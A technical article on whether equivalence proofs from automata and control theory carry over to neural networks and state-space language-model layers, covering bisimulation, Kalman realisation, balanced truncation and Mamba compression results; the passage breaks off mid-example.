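# Whether Equivalence Proofs from Control Theory Apply to Neural Networks and Large Language Models

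## What it takes to prove two machines equivalent

In automata theory and control theory, two systems are equivalent when they produce the same output after every possible sequence of inputs. Automata theory is the mathematics of abstract machines that step from one state to another, and control theory deals with systems that people or devices steer through inputs, such as engines, aircraft and chemical plants. Both fields have methods for proving equivalence. An engineer who replaces a circuit with a cheaper one can use such a proof to show that the two will produce the same output after any series of signals, however long. Testing alone cannot show this, because there are infinitely many input sequences and a test covers only finitely many.

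Neural networks also turn inputs into outputs, and developers compress them, retrain them, move them to other hardware, or offer them through an interface that hides their internals. Whether the classical proofs apply in these cases depends on the kind of network, and mostly on whether it meets the proofs' conditions.

### State machines and their behaviour

A state machine is in exactly one state at any moment. Each input moves it to a next state, and each state comes with an output. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, write such a machine as

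S = (X, x₀, δ, o)

where X is the set of states and x₀ is the start state. The transition function δ: X × I → X takes a state and an input to the next state, and the output function o: X → O gives the output of each state. I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs. Their paper concerns theories of consciousness, but the construction in it is close to the textbook one, as they point out themselves.

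Moore (1956) studied machines of this kind, now called Moore machines, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. In a Mealy machine, the other common variety, the output depends on both the current state and the current input. Yodaiken (2026), in *Formal Methods, Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*, discusses both alongside the recogniser, a machine that outputs only yes or no. A recogniser is a Moore machine with two possible outputs, so any result that holds for all Moore machines also applies to recognisers.

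The transition function covers one input at a time. Applying it repeatedly gives the state that a machine reaches from x after a whole sequence w, written δ*(x, w). The behaviour of a state x is then the function

b_x(w) = o(δ*(x, w))

which gives the output after every finite input sequence w. For the empty sequence the value is simply o(x). Two states x and y are equivalent when b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w, and two machines are behaviourally equivalent when their start states have the same behaviour. "Behaviour" here covers every response the machine would give, including responses to inputs that nobody will ever try. A log of past inputs and outputs, even a very long one, is only a sample of it.

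### Merging the states of a parity machine

Kanai and Ma illustrate the theory with a machine that tracks parity, meaning whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. The machine has four states and two inputs.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

Kanai and Ma don't specify a start state, so we will use state a. Two states would be enough for this job, and a simple procedure finds them.

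The procedure first groups the states by output, into {a, b} for even and {c, d} for odd, because states with different outputs can't be equivalent. It then checks whether any input sends two members of one group into different groups. Input 0 swaps a and b, so both stay in the even group. Input 1 sends a to c and b to d, which are both in the odd group. Similarly, input 0 swaps c and d, and input 1 sends them to a and b. No group has to split, so the procedure stops, and each group becomes a single state, E for even and O for odd. Input 0 leaves each state unchanged, and input 1 sends each to the other.

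The procedure can safely stop here because, whatever input arrives, a and b move to states that again share a group. The same is true after every later input, so checking eight table entries is enough to prove that their outputs agree on all of the infinitely many input sequences.

Suppose instead that input 1 sends d to c rather than to b. Then c and d are no longer equivalent, because input 1 leads from c to an even state and from d to an odd one. Input 1 also takes a to c and b to d, which are now in different groups, so a and b are not equivalent either. No states can be merged, so all four remain. The sequence 1, 1 is a counterexample to the equivalence of a and b, because it leads from a back to a, with output "even", and from b to c, with output "odd".

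In general, the procedure first removes every state that no input sequence can reach from the start state, then groups the remaining states. Merging each group into a single state gives the minimal machine, the smallest state machine with the given behaviour. Merging is legitimate because equivalent states have equivalent successors. The behaviour of δ(x, i) on a sequence w is the behaviour of x on the longer sequence iw, so if x and y agree on all sequences, their successors under i do too. The merged machine therefore has a well-defined transition function.

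### Why the minimal machine settles the question

Kanai and Ma prove that two machines with the same inputs, outputs and complete behaviour have the same minimal machine, apart from the names of its states. They construct this minimal machine from the behaviour alone.

Let B be the machine's behaviour, where B(u) is the output after the input sequence u. For each u, define the residual behaviour B_u by B_u(v) = B(uv), which describes what the machine does after it has received u. Different sequences often leave the same residual. The parity machine has only two, one for sequences with an even number of 1s and one for sequences with an odd number. The distinct residuals can serve as the states of a machine with behaviour B. Its start state is B, input i leads from B_u to B_ui, and the output of B_u is B(u).

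In any other machine with behaviour B, the state reached after a sequence u maps to the residual B_u. This map is consistent because two sequences that lead to the same state have the same residual, and it preserves outputs and transitions. Two states map to the same residual exactly when they are equivalent, so merging equivalent states produces the machine of residuals. Any two machines with behaviour B therefore reduce to the same machine.

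The theorem lets us test whether two finite machines are equivalent by reducing each to its minimal form and checking whether the results match. It also shows which behaviours no finite machine can produce. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, for recognisers, that a finite machine exists exactly when the number of residuals is finite, and that this number is the size of the smallest machine. For example, suppose a device reports whether it has received equally many 0s and 1s. After five 1s it needs five 0s to reach balance, and after six 1s it needs six. Each number of 1s therefore leaves a different residual, so no finite machine can perform this task.

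Yodaiken, drawing on Davide Sangiorgi's history of the subject, traces the merging procedure to David Huffman and Moore in the 1950s. In 1971 John Hopcroft found a version whose running time, for a fixed set of inputs, grows as n log n, where n is the number of states. It can therefore easily handle a machine with a million states.

Control theory has its own counterpart. In the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman developed realisation theory for linear systems, in which the next state and the output are weighted sums of the current state and the input. A realisation is a concrete system that produces a given input-output behaviour. Kalman showed that the smallest realisation is unique up to a change of coordinates. To find it, one removes the directions of the state that no input can reach and those that never affect the output, much as one drops a machine's unreachable states and merges its equivalent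 ones. One can then check whether two linear systems are equivalent with a finite matrix calculation. According to *Approximate Bisimulation*, a paper by Antoine Girard and George Pappas, control and computing were once parts of a broader system science and then developed separately for a long time.

### Experiments from outside

Everything so far assumes access to the transition tables. Moore also asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine without them. The experimenter chooses a sequence of inputs, possibly basing each one on the machine's earlier responses, and records the outputs.

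If an experimenter knows that one machine has at most m states and the other at most n, Moore's result guarantees that any difference between them can be revealed by some input sequence of length at most m + n − 1. This bound comes from the merging procedure, which puts both machines into one table with m + n rows and groups the rows by output. If there is only one group, every output is the same and the machines cannot differ, so the argument assumes at least two. Each further round looks one input further ahead and adds at least one group, until a round adds none and the procedure stops. Because there cannot be more groups than rows, the splitting ends after at most m + n − 2 rounds, and states that still share a group will always share it. A Mealy machine needs an input to produce even its first output, which adds one to the count, so m + n − 1 covers both Moore and Mealy machines.

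An experimenter can therefore prove two machines equivalent without looking inside them, by trying every sequence of that length and restarting both machines each time. For two machines with ten states each and two possible inputs, this means trying 524,288 sequences of length 19. If each machine has ten bits of memory, and so up to 1,024 states, the length rises to 2,047 and the number of sequences has more than 600 digits. Given the tables, the merging procedure could check the same two machines almost immediately.

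No finite experiment can prove two machines equivalent without a limit on their number of states. For example, a machine could copy the parity machine for its first thousand inputs and give the opposite answer from then on. It would need about two thousand states, because it has to count its inputs. An experiment with at most a thousand inputs could not distinguish the two machines. A longer experiment could, but it would fail to detect a similar machine with a long enough counter.

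Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same results but behave differently somewhere else. Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, a paper on quantum physics, explains that the transitions an observer has recorded may be the complete rule of a small machine or a fragment of the rule of a larger one. Observation can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Fields adds that an observer can still build a model of the system and test it further, but the theorem rules out treating the model as complete on the basis of the observations. A proof of equivalence therefore needs a limit on the number of states from another source, such as the people who built the machine.

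### Bisimulation, exact and approximate

There is a way to prove two machines equivalent without minimising either. It consists in finding a suitable pairing of their states and checking it one step at a time. The pairing is a bisimulation. Let S have states X, transition function δ and output function o, and let T have states Y, transition function γ and output function p. A set R of pairs (x, y) is a bisimulation between S and T if every pair in R meets two conditions:

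- o(x) = p(y), so the paired states have equal outputs;
- (δ(x, i), γ(y, i)) is again in R for every input i, so the same input takes paired states to paired states.

If R also contains the pair of start states, the machines are equivalent. The start states have equal outputs, each input takes the machines to another pair with equal outputs, and the argument repeats for input sequences of any length. For the four-state parity machine and its two-state reduction, the pairs (a, E), (b, E), (c, O) and (d, O) form such an R.

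The method also works when there are infinitely many pairs of states, too many to list. Suppose one machine is the two-state parity machine and the other counts the 1s it has received and reports whether the count is even. The counting machine has infinitely many states, but one rule describes all the pairs: every even count is paired with E, and every odd count with O. An input of 0 changes neither machine's state. An input of 1 adds one to the count and switches the parity machine to its other state, so the new states are also paired. Checking these two inputs therefore covers every pair.

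Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, define bisimulation more generally to include nondeterministic systems, in which one input can lead to several next states. For every move one system can make, the other must have a matching move that leads to a paired state. Bisimulation is equivalent to equal behaviour for deterministic systems, but stricter for nondeterministic ones.

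Robin Milner, whose 1971 work on simulation between programs was a forerunner of the idea, later illustrated the gap with two boxes whose buttons are sometimes locked. The boxes allow the same sequences of button presses, but after a press on *a*, the deterministic box always has *b* and *c* unlocked, while the other sometimes has only *c* unlocked. Milner took this to show that automata theory needed a stronger notion of equality. Yodaiken objects that Milner had restricted the comparison to recognisers. If the output of each state is the list of unlocked buttons, an experimenter can tell the boxes apart by their outputs. Both are right about the example, because two systems can be equivalent under one choice of outputs and different under another.

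Exact equality of outputs is a harsh requirement once the outputs are measurements or long decimal numbers. Kanai and Ma call complete behavioural equivalence an idealisation, and expect empirical work to need approximate or probabilistic versions. Girard and Pappas describe exact relations between systems that interact with the physical world as restrictive and not robust. Their remedy is to put a bound on the difference. Let d measure the distance between two outputs and let η be a number of zero or more. An approximate bisimulation with precision η is a set R of pairs such that, for every pair (x, y) in R,

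- d(o(x), p(y)) ≤ η;
- (δ(x, i), γ(y, i)) is again in R for every input i.

Only the condition on outputs has changed. With η = 0 the definition is the exact one again.

The condition on successors keeps the error within η at every later time. For example, suppose a system's state and output are the same number, and at each step the system halves that number and adds the input. If one copy starts at 0, another starts at 1, and both receive the same inputs, the gap between them halves at every step. The set of all pairs of numbers at most 1 apart is therefore an approximate bisimulation with η = 1. If the system doubles its number instead of halving it, the gap grows to 2, 4, 8 and so on. No η bounds the gap between copies that start at different numbers, however close those numbers are.

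Girard and Pappas give a procedure for finding the largest relation of this kind. It starts with every pair of states whose outputs lie within η of each other, then repeatedly removes each pair in which one state has a move that the other cannot match. The process ends if there are finitely many states. It may go on forever if there are infinitely many, but under mild continuity conditions the shrinking sets still converge to the largest relation. Their alternative for continuous systems is to look for a function of two states that is never smaller than the gap between the outputs and does not grow as the systems run. In the halving example, the distance between the two numbers meets both conditions. Such a function gives an upper limit on the error, and this limit may be larger than the true error but is often much easier to find.

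Exact bisimilarity is an equivalence relation, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Girard and Pappas point out that approximate bisimilarity is not transitive. If A is within η of B and B is within η of C, the guarantee is only that A is within 2η of C. A developer who alters a system ten times, each time staying within η of the previous version, can guarantee only that the last version is within 10η of the original. For the same reason, one cannot simply merge all states that are close to each other, since a chain of close neighbours may connect two states that are far apart. The theorem about a unique minimal machine does not hold for approximate bisimilarity.

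Machines that act at random raise a similar difficulty. According to *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011), the usual definition of probabilistic bisimulation matches probabilities "only when they are identical". A machine that moves to a certain state with probability 0.5 is therefore not equivalent to one that does so with probability 0.5001. The same paper defines a distance that measures how far two states are from being equivalent. It uses the Kantorovich metric, which is the least effort needed to rearrange one probability distribution into another.

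### What an exact proof assumes

These methods prove exact equivalence only under certain conditions:

- Both machines have the same set of inputs and the same set of outputs, fixed in advance.
- The person doing the proof knows the transition rule of each machine. On a computer this means the rule that the hardware actually carries out, rounding included. Moore's bound offers a substitute, at the price of exhaustive testing, for someone who knows a limit on the number of states.
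- The machines are deterministic, or their probabilities are known exactly. Estimates from samples are not enough, since a difference in the fourth decimal place already breaks an exact probabilistic bisimulation.
- Either the states are few enough to enumerate, or the machines have a structure that makes enumeration unnecessary, as with the counting machine above or with linear systems.

### Neural networks as machines

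A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, then adds up the results and a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough for the purpose. Most units then apply a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear function between them, several layers of units would be equivalent to a single linear calculation.

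A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers once, from input to output, and keeps no memory between inputs. Two such networks are therefore equivalent when they compute the same function. A recurrent network receives a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers h from one step to the next. It updates h by the rule h′ = f(h, x), where x is the new item. Here f is a transition function in the sense given above, and the possible values of h are the states. If h can hold arbitrary real numbers, there are infinitely many states. A hundred 16-bit numbers allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations, which is finite but far too many to list.

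Large language models are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and most use a design called the transformer. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it combines information from the tokens up to that point and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate step picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The natural counterpart of the state is the text so far, so the number of states depends on how much text the model can take in. If the output is defined as the list of probabilities, it can be a deterministic function of the text even when the token that a user sees is picked at random.

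### How hard a question can be

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. By this standard, it is easy to decide whether two deterministic finite machines are equivalent, because the merging procedure is fast. The same question can be much harder for other kinds of machine.

A problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Equivalence is often in coNP, because an input on which two networks give different outputs proves that they differ, and running both networks on it checks the proof. A "yes" answer may have no short proof. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one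 exists. The known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest among those that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for solving them. One example is deciding whether two regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, are equivalent when the notation includes a shorthand for writing a pattern twice in a row.

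A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however much time and memory it uses. Equivalence is undecidable for pushdown automata, which are finite machines with an unlimited stack of memory that they can access only at the top. Géraud Sénizergues proved that an algorithm exists for deterministic pushdown automata, so a modest restriction on the machines can make equivalence decidable.

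All these labels describe the worst case over a family of machines. A particular pair from a coNP-complete family may take only a second to check. Even where the general problem is undecidable, someone may find a bisimulation between two particular machines and prove them equivalent in a few lines.

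## Linear systems and the linear layers of language models

A finite matrix calculation can prove two linear systems equivalent, even though such systems usually have infinitely many states. Some language models contain layers that are linear systems, and researchers have begun to compress those layers with methods from control theory.

### A finite test for linear systems

A linear system that runs in steps follows two equations:

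x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the current input, x the current state, x′ the next state and y the output. Each may be a list of numbers, and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices (tables of numbers) that multiply these lists. The entries of x are the state variables.

Suppose that the state starts at zero and that the inputs are u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on. The first three outputs are then

y₀ = Du₀

y₁ = Du₁ + CBu₀

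y₂ = Du₂ + CBu₁ + CABu₀

and the pattern continues. An input affects the output through D at once, through CB one step later, through CAB two steps later, and through CAᵏB after k + 1 steps. Together these matrices form the impulse response, which an experimenter could record by sending in a single pulse followed by zeros. Systems with the same impulse response turn every input sequence into the same output sequence, as Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, recall. If two impulse responses differ anywhere, a single pulse is a counterexample.

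Two linear systems can be compared by checking only finitely many terms of their impulse responses. If the systems have n₁ and n₂ state variables, running them on the same input and subtracting their outputs gives a single linear system with n = n₁ + n₂ state variables. Let A, B and C be the matrices of this combined system. Each term CAᵏB is then the difference between the corresponding terms of the two original systems. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers I, A, …, Aⁿ⁻¹, so CAⁿB is the same weighted sum of CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B. If all of these are zero, then CAⁿB is zero too, and repeating the argument shows that every later term is zero. Two systems that start at zero are therefore equivalent exactly when their D matrices agree and their impulse response terms CAᵏB, each computed from that system's own matrices, agree for every k from 0 to n₁ + n₂ − 1.

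The systems x′ = 0.5x + u, y = 2x and x′ = 0.5x + 2u, y = x are equivalent. Both have D = 0 and one state variable, so it is enough to compare CAᵏB for k = 0 and k = 1. The first system gives 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the second gives 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. A bisimulation also shows the equivalence by pairing each state x of the first system with the state 2x of the second. Both states output 2x, and an input u takes them to 0.5x + u and x + 2u, so the second state is still twice the first.

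Both checks are necessary. If the second system had 0.4 in place of 0.5, CB would still be 2, but CAB would be 0.8 instead of 1. After a pulse of 1, the first system would output 0, 2, 1 and the altered second system 0, 2, 0.8. The starting state also matters, because if both original systems start at 1, their first outputs are 2 and 1 respectively. For nonzero starting states x₀, one must also compare CAᵏx₀ over the same range of k.

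An experimenter can run this test without seeing the matrices if the number of state variables has a known limit and the measurements are exact. It is enough to send one pulse into each input channel and record the output at the pulse and the n₁ + n₂ outputs after it. For two systems with ten state variables each, that means 21 outputs per channel, compared with 524,288 sequences in Moore's test of two ten-state machines. The linear test is shorter because a linear system's response to any sequence is the sum of its responses to the separate inputs. The experimenter must therefore know beforehand that both systems are linear.

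### The smallest linear system

A realisation of a linear system's behaviour is a choice of A, B, C and D that produces it. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for switching between realisations. If (A, B, C, D) is one, then so is (T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B, CT, D) for any invertible matrix T. This change of state coordinates describes the same state with different variables, and T and T⁻¹ cancel in every CAᵏB. In the example above, T is 0.5.

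A realisation may also have more variables than it needs, and the surplus can be hard to spot. Consider a system with two state variables p and q:

p′ = 0.5p + u, q′ = 0.5q + u, y = p + q

Both variables receive the input and both affect the output, so neither looks superfluous. But if they start at zero they remain equal forever. In the new coordinates s = p + q and d = p − q, the system becomes

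s′ = 0.5s + 2u, d′ = 0.5d, y = s

No input reaches d, and d does not affect the output. Deleting it leaves the second system of the earlier example.

A realisation is minimal when it is both controllable and observable. It is controllable if inputs can steer the state from any value to any other in finite time, and observable if the inputs and finitely many outputs determine the starting state. The system with p and q is neither, because no input can make p and q differ and no output would reveal a difference if there were one. By Kalman's theorem, exactly one T connects any two minimal realisations of the same behaviour.

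The behaviour alone determines how many state variables a minimal realisation has. The impulse response can be arranged in an infinite table called the Hankel matrix, with CAⁱ⁺ʲB in row i and column j. This matrix maps past inputs to future outputs. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is the smallest possible number of state variables, much as the number of residual behaviours is the smallest possible number of states for a finite machine. In the example, the impulse response is 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, so each row is half the one above and the rank is one. The impulse response 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on gives infinite rank, so no system with finitely many state variables can produce it.

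### Balanced truncation

In practice, few directions of the state have exactly no effect, but many have very little. Balanced truncation is a method for removing these, and it comes with a bound on the resulting error. It requires a stable system, in which the state dies away once the input stops. Two matrices called Gramians, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, measure how much each direction matters:

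P = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

Q = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (Aᵀ)²CᵀCA² + …

P measures how strongly inputs drive each direction, and Q how strongly each direction affects later outputs. The square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the number of non-zero ones is the size of the minimal realisation. For a minimal realisation, one can choose coordinates in which P and Q are the same diagonal matrix, with these values on the diagonal. Each variable then has a single score for both purposes. Balanced truncation keeps the r variables with the highest scores and deletes the others. If y is the original output and ŷ the output of the smaller system, then

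‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ)‖u‖

where ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared inputs over time, and ‖y − ŷ‖ measures the error in the same way.

For the system x′ = 0.5x + u, y = 2x, P is 4/3 and Q is 16/3. These values are swapped for its equivalent partner. The Hankel singular value is 8/3 for both systems because a change of coordinates does not alter it. Deleting the only state variable leaves an output of zero, and the bound allows an error of up to 5.33 times the size of the input. The true worst case is 4 times the size of the input, which a long constant input approaches. The bound is somewhat loose, but it holds for every input sequence, which no set of tests can establish. The error it allows grows with the size of the input, and a constant input of 1 has size 100 after 10,000 steps.

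### State-space layers

A state-space layer is a neural network layer with the form of a linear system. It turns one sequence of vectors into another and carries a state from each position to the next. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers as the place where engineers can study the inside of a language model through controllability, observability and stability. How far the classical results apply depends on the kind of layer.

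In S4, an early design from 2021, and its successor S5, the matrices do not change after training. These layers are time-invariant as well as linear, so the equivalence test applies to them directly, and so does the truncation bound when they are stable. Mamba, a design from 2023 that developers have used for language models, computes part of its matrices from the current token. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, writes the rule for one state variable as

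x′ = exp(ΔA)x + ΔBu

where A is a fixed negative number, while B and the step size Δ depend on the token. So does C, which determines how the state affects the output. This dependence is a form of gating, since it controls how much of each input enters the state.

Once a system has gating, its response to a pulse no longer determines its response to other inputs. For example, the systems x′ = 0.5x + u and x′ = 0.5x + u² both output x, but the second multiplies each input by a gate equal to the input itself. They respond identically to a pulse of 1, and to every sequence of 0s and 1s, but a pulse of 2 adds 2 to the first system's state and 4 to the second's.

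The linear theory applies to each S4 layer separately, because a network of S4 layers is not linear as a whole. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a general definition, covering both S4 and Mamba networks, that includes a nonlinear function after every layer and often a normalisation step that rescales the numbers. The theory is still useful for exact proofs about the whole network, because replacing a layer with an equivalent smaller one passes the same numbers to everything downstream and so leaves the network's function unchanged.

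Such a proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. Merrill and colleagues point out that a computer can evaluate the same layer step by step or as one large sum. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic but may give different results in floating-point arithmetic.

### Compressing layers with fixed matrices

Ordinary training tends to produce layers whose Hankel singular values fall off slowly, so little can be deleted, and no change of coordinates can help. Schwerdtner and colleagues instead penalize the sum of these values during training, then apply balanced truncation. They tested networks of four or six layers on sequence tasks, including classifying small greyscale images fed in pixel by pixel. With 80% of the state variables removed, the network trained with the penalty classified 81.4% of the images correctly, compared with 21.1%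 for one trained without it. With 90% removed, its accuracy fell to 51.1%. On film reviews, accuracy with the penalty was still 86.4% after 90% of the variables were removed, while the network without the penalty did no better than guessing. The penalty helped much less on the task of deciding whether a path connects two points, where accuracy was close to chance with 80% of the variables removed.

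Chahine and colleagues truncate during training. Their image network began with 384 state variables per layer and ended with about 93 on average. It reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the full-sized network and 81.8% for one that started with about 93. On several other tasks, small networks trained from scratch did just as well. Because training continues after each truncation, the truncation bound does not limit the difference between the final network and any larger one. The bound does limit the difference between each layer and its compressed version in the experiment by Schwerdtner and colleagues, but the accuracy figures measure task performance, not the difference between outputs.

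State-space layers usually run fast because A is diagonal, so each state variable evolves separately. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) objects that balancing destroys this structure. Schwerdtner and colleagues restore it with a second change of coordinates after truncation.

### Compressing Mamba

Chahine and colleagues give three reasons why balanced truncation doesn't fit Mamba. Mamba's matrices change at every step, so there is no single pair of Gramians. Its channels share B and C, so balancing each channel separately would disrupt the others. Its software also assumes a fixed state size. They work around these problems by averaging the matrices over many inputs and balancing the resulting linear system. On film reviews, this cut the state from 128 variables to about 12 with competitive accuracy. The result is weak evidence for the method, however, because deleting variables at random worked about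 as well on average and accuracy hardly depended on state size.

Bhattacharya measured the error caused by deleting variables from a Mamba layer on particular texts. The variables in a channel do not interact, so the channel's output is the sum of their contributions, and one can calculate the exact error from deleting any subset of them. Which variables mattered depended on the text. In the most affected layers, using a fixed selection of variables caused about twice the error of selecting them for each passage. Most of this variation disappeared when Bhattacharya held B at its average value.

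He also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Deleting the half of the variables with the lowest Hankel scores raised perplexity from 12.38 to 14.52 in a model with 130 million weights, and from 4.48 to 4.96 in Falcon-Mamba, which has 7 billion. Bhattacharya notes that the bound for balanced truncation does not cover layers pruned this way. His own error formula is exact for one layer on one passage, but the errors of different layers do not combine into an error for the whole model, because each deletion changes the inputs of later layers.

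One part of the classical theory still holds fully in Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. Each unit of a layer, called a head, multiplies its whole state by a single number at each step, so changing the state's coordinates does not affect this multiplication. In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) rotated the coordinates of trained models and got exactly the same perplexity when they kept all 128 directions of the state. They then discarded the lowest-ranked directions. They computed their Gramians by averaging over 4,096 tokens of sample text, and they say that the guarantees for time-invariant systems do not carry over.

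The tests covered five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion weights. The table shows the average rise in perplexity and how much the models retained of their original ability to recall a five-digit number from earlier in the text. GHOST is an existing method that scores each state variable separately.

| State kept | Method | Rise in perplexity | Recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | GHOST | 1.6 | 67% |
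| Half | Balanced, same size in every layer | 0.8 | 69% |
| Half | Balanced, size chosen per layer | 0.3 | 97% |
| Quarter | GHOST | 111 | 1% |
| Quarter | Balanced, same size in every layer | 3.0 | 5% |
| Quarter | Balanced, size chosen per layer | 1.3 | 77% |

Most of the figure of 111 comes from a single model. Perplexity was a poor guide to whether a compressed model behaves like the original. In the smallest model, two ways of dividing the same total state among the layers differed by only 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. At half the state, the method with the best recall lost 8.8 percentage points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, although its perplexity barely changed.

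### How errors grow over time

A small error at each step does not guarantee a small error after many steps. Let e be the current gap between the states of two systems that receive the same inputs. Suppose that a step multiplies an existing gap by at most L and adds at most d to it. Then

e′ ≤ Le + d

If L is below 1, the system is contracting, and old errors shrink as new ones are added. With L = 0.9, d = 0.01 and no gap at the start, the gap always stays below d/(1 − L) = 0.1. After 100 steps, the bound reaches 1 with L = 1 and about 1,378 with L = 1.1. In the last case, the actual gap may be far smaller, but the bound is too large to be useful.

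The contracting case yields an approximate bisimulation. If two states are at most 0.1 apart, then after one step they are at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1 apart, so the set of all such pairs satisfies the condition on successors. For a stable linear system, there is always a way to measure distance so that every step shrinks the gap between states. A nonlinear system may not have one. *Signature-Based Universal Bilinear Approximations for Nonlinear Systems and Model Order Reduction* (2025) studies systems in which the input multiplies the state, and finds that existing error bounds do not extend easily to them because the bounds require stability.

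In Mamba, the factor exp(ΔA) always lies between 0 and 1, so the gap between the states of two copies of a layer shrinks if they receive the same inputs. But a layer that retains information for thousands of tokens needs a factor very close to 1. With L = 0.999 and d = 0.01, the limit on the gap is 10 instead of 0.1. After the first compressed layer, the later layers of the original and compressed networks also receive different inputs, so their gates differ.

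Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, derive a bound for a whole network of stable linear layers with quadratic functions and normalisation between them. The bound multiplies each layer's error by a factor for every later layer, and this factor contains the square root of the sequence length, which is 64 for a text of 4,096 characters. If the other terms in the factor came to 1, each later layer would multiply the error by 65, and five later layers would multiply it by more than a billion. The bound is more useful for deciding where to cut than for predicting the error. It implies that early layers should keep more of their state. Sakamoto and Sato used it to remove about 60% of a network's trainable parameters without retraining, while maintaining its performance on film reviews.

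Measured errors can grow much more slowly than such a bound allows. Shang and colleagues compared the perplexity of original and half-state models on texts of different lengths. Between 128 and 2,048 tokens, the percentage by which compression raised perplexity grew 2.2-fold when every layer kept the same number of directions. It grew only 1.3-fold, to 2.0%, for a version that divided the state unevenly and protected the layers most important for predicting the last word of a passage. The original models were trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so these measurements do not show what happens on longer texts.

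## Two small feedforward networks checked on every input

Feedforward networks have no memory, so a proof that two of them are equivalent has to cover only single inputs, not sequences. There are infinitely many possible inputs, because each is a list of numbers that can take any value in some range. A solver can still check them all if the networks use ReLU units, because such a network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, so complete checks are practical only for small networks.

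### Three kinds of equivalence

Let f and g be two networks with the same inputs and outputs, and let X be a set of inputs, called the input region. Researchers usually choose a box, which gives each input number a lower and an upper limit. The networks are

- strictly equivalent on X if f(x) = g(x) for every x in X;
- ε-equivalent on X if ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X, where ‖·‖ is usually the largest difference in any one output;
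- top-1 equivalent on X if f and g give their highest score to the same answer for every x in X.

Top-1 equivalence is meant for classifiers, which give each possible answer a score and choose the answer with the highest one.

Neither ε-equivalence nor top-1 equivalence implies the other. If f scores two answers 0.50 and 0.49, and g scores them 0.49 and 0.50, the outputs differ by only 0.01 but the networks choose different answers. If g multiplies all of f's scores by ten, the networks always choose the same answer, but their scores may be far apart. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) found pairs of digit-recognition networks for which the two checks gave different results on the same input region.

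Strict equivalence can hold between networks with quite different weights. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Exchanging the two inputs gives another network:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every real number z, f simplifies to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and g to ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both equal x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ otherwise, so the networks agree on all pairs of real numbers.

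Compressing a network by removing or rounding weights usually changes its outputs slightly, so most research on compressed networks concerns ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence rather than exact equivalence.

### How a solver covers every input

A ReLU unit has two linear cases, one for negative inputs and one for all others. Once a solver has fixed the case for every unit in both networks, each network is a linear function of its input, and linear inequalities define which inputs produce those cases. Finding the largest difference between the two networks on those inputs is then a linear programme, which fast algorithms can solve.

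The solver can check ε-equivalence by computing the largest difference in every combination of cases. If one exceeds ε, the linear programme also gives the input where it occurs, which is a counterexample. If none does, the networks are ε-equivalent on the whole region.

For example, take these two networks on the region from −1 to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

g(x) = 1.1·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

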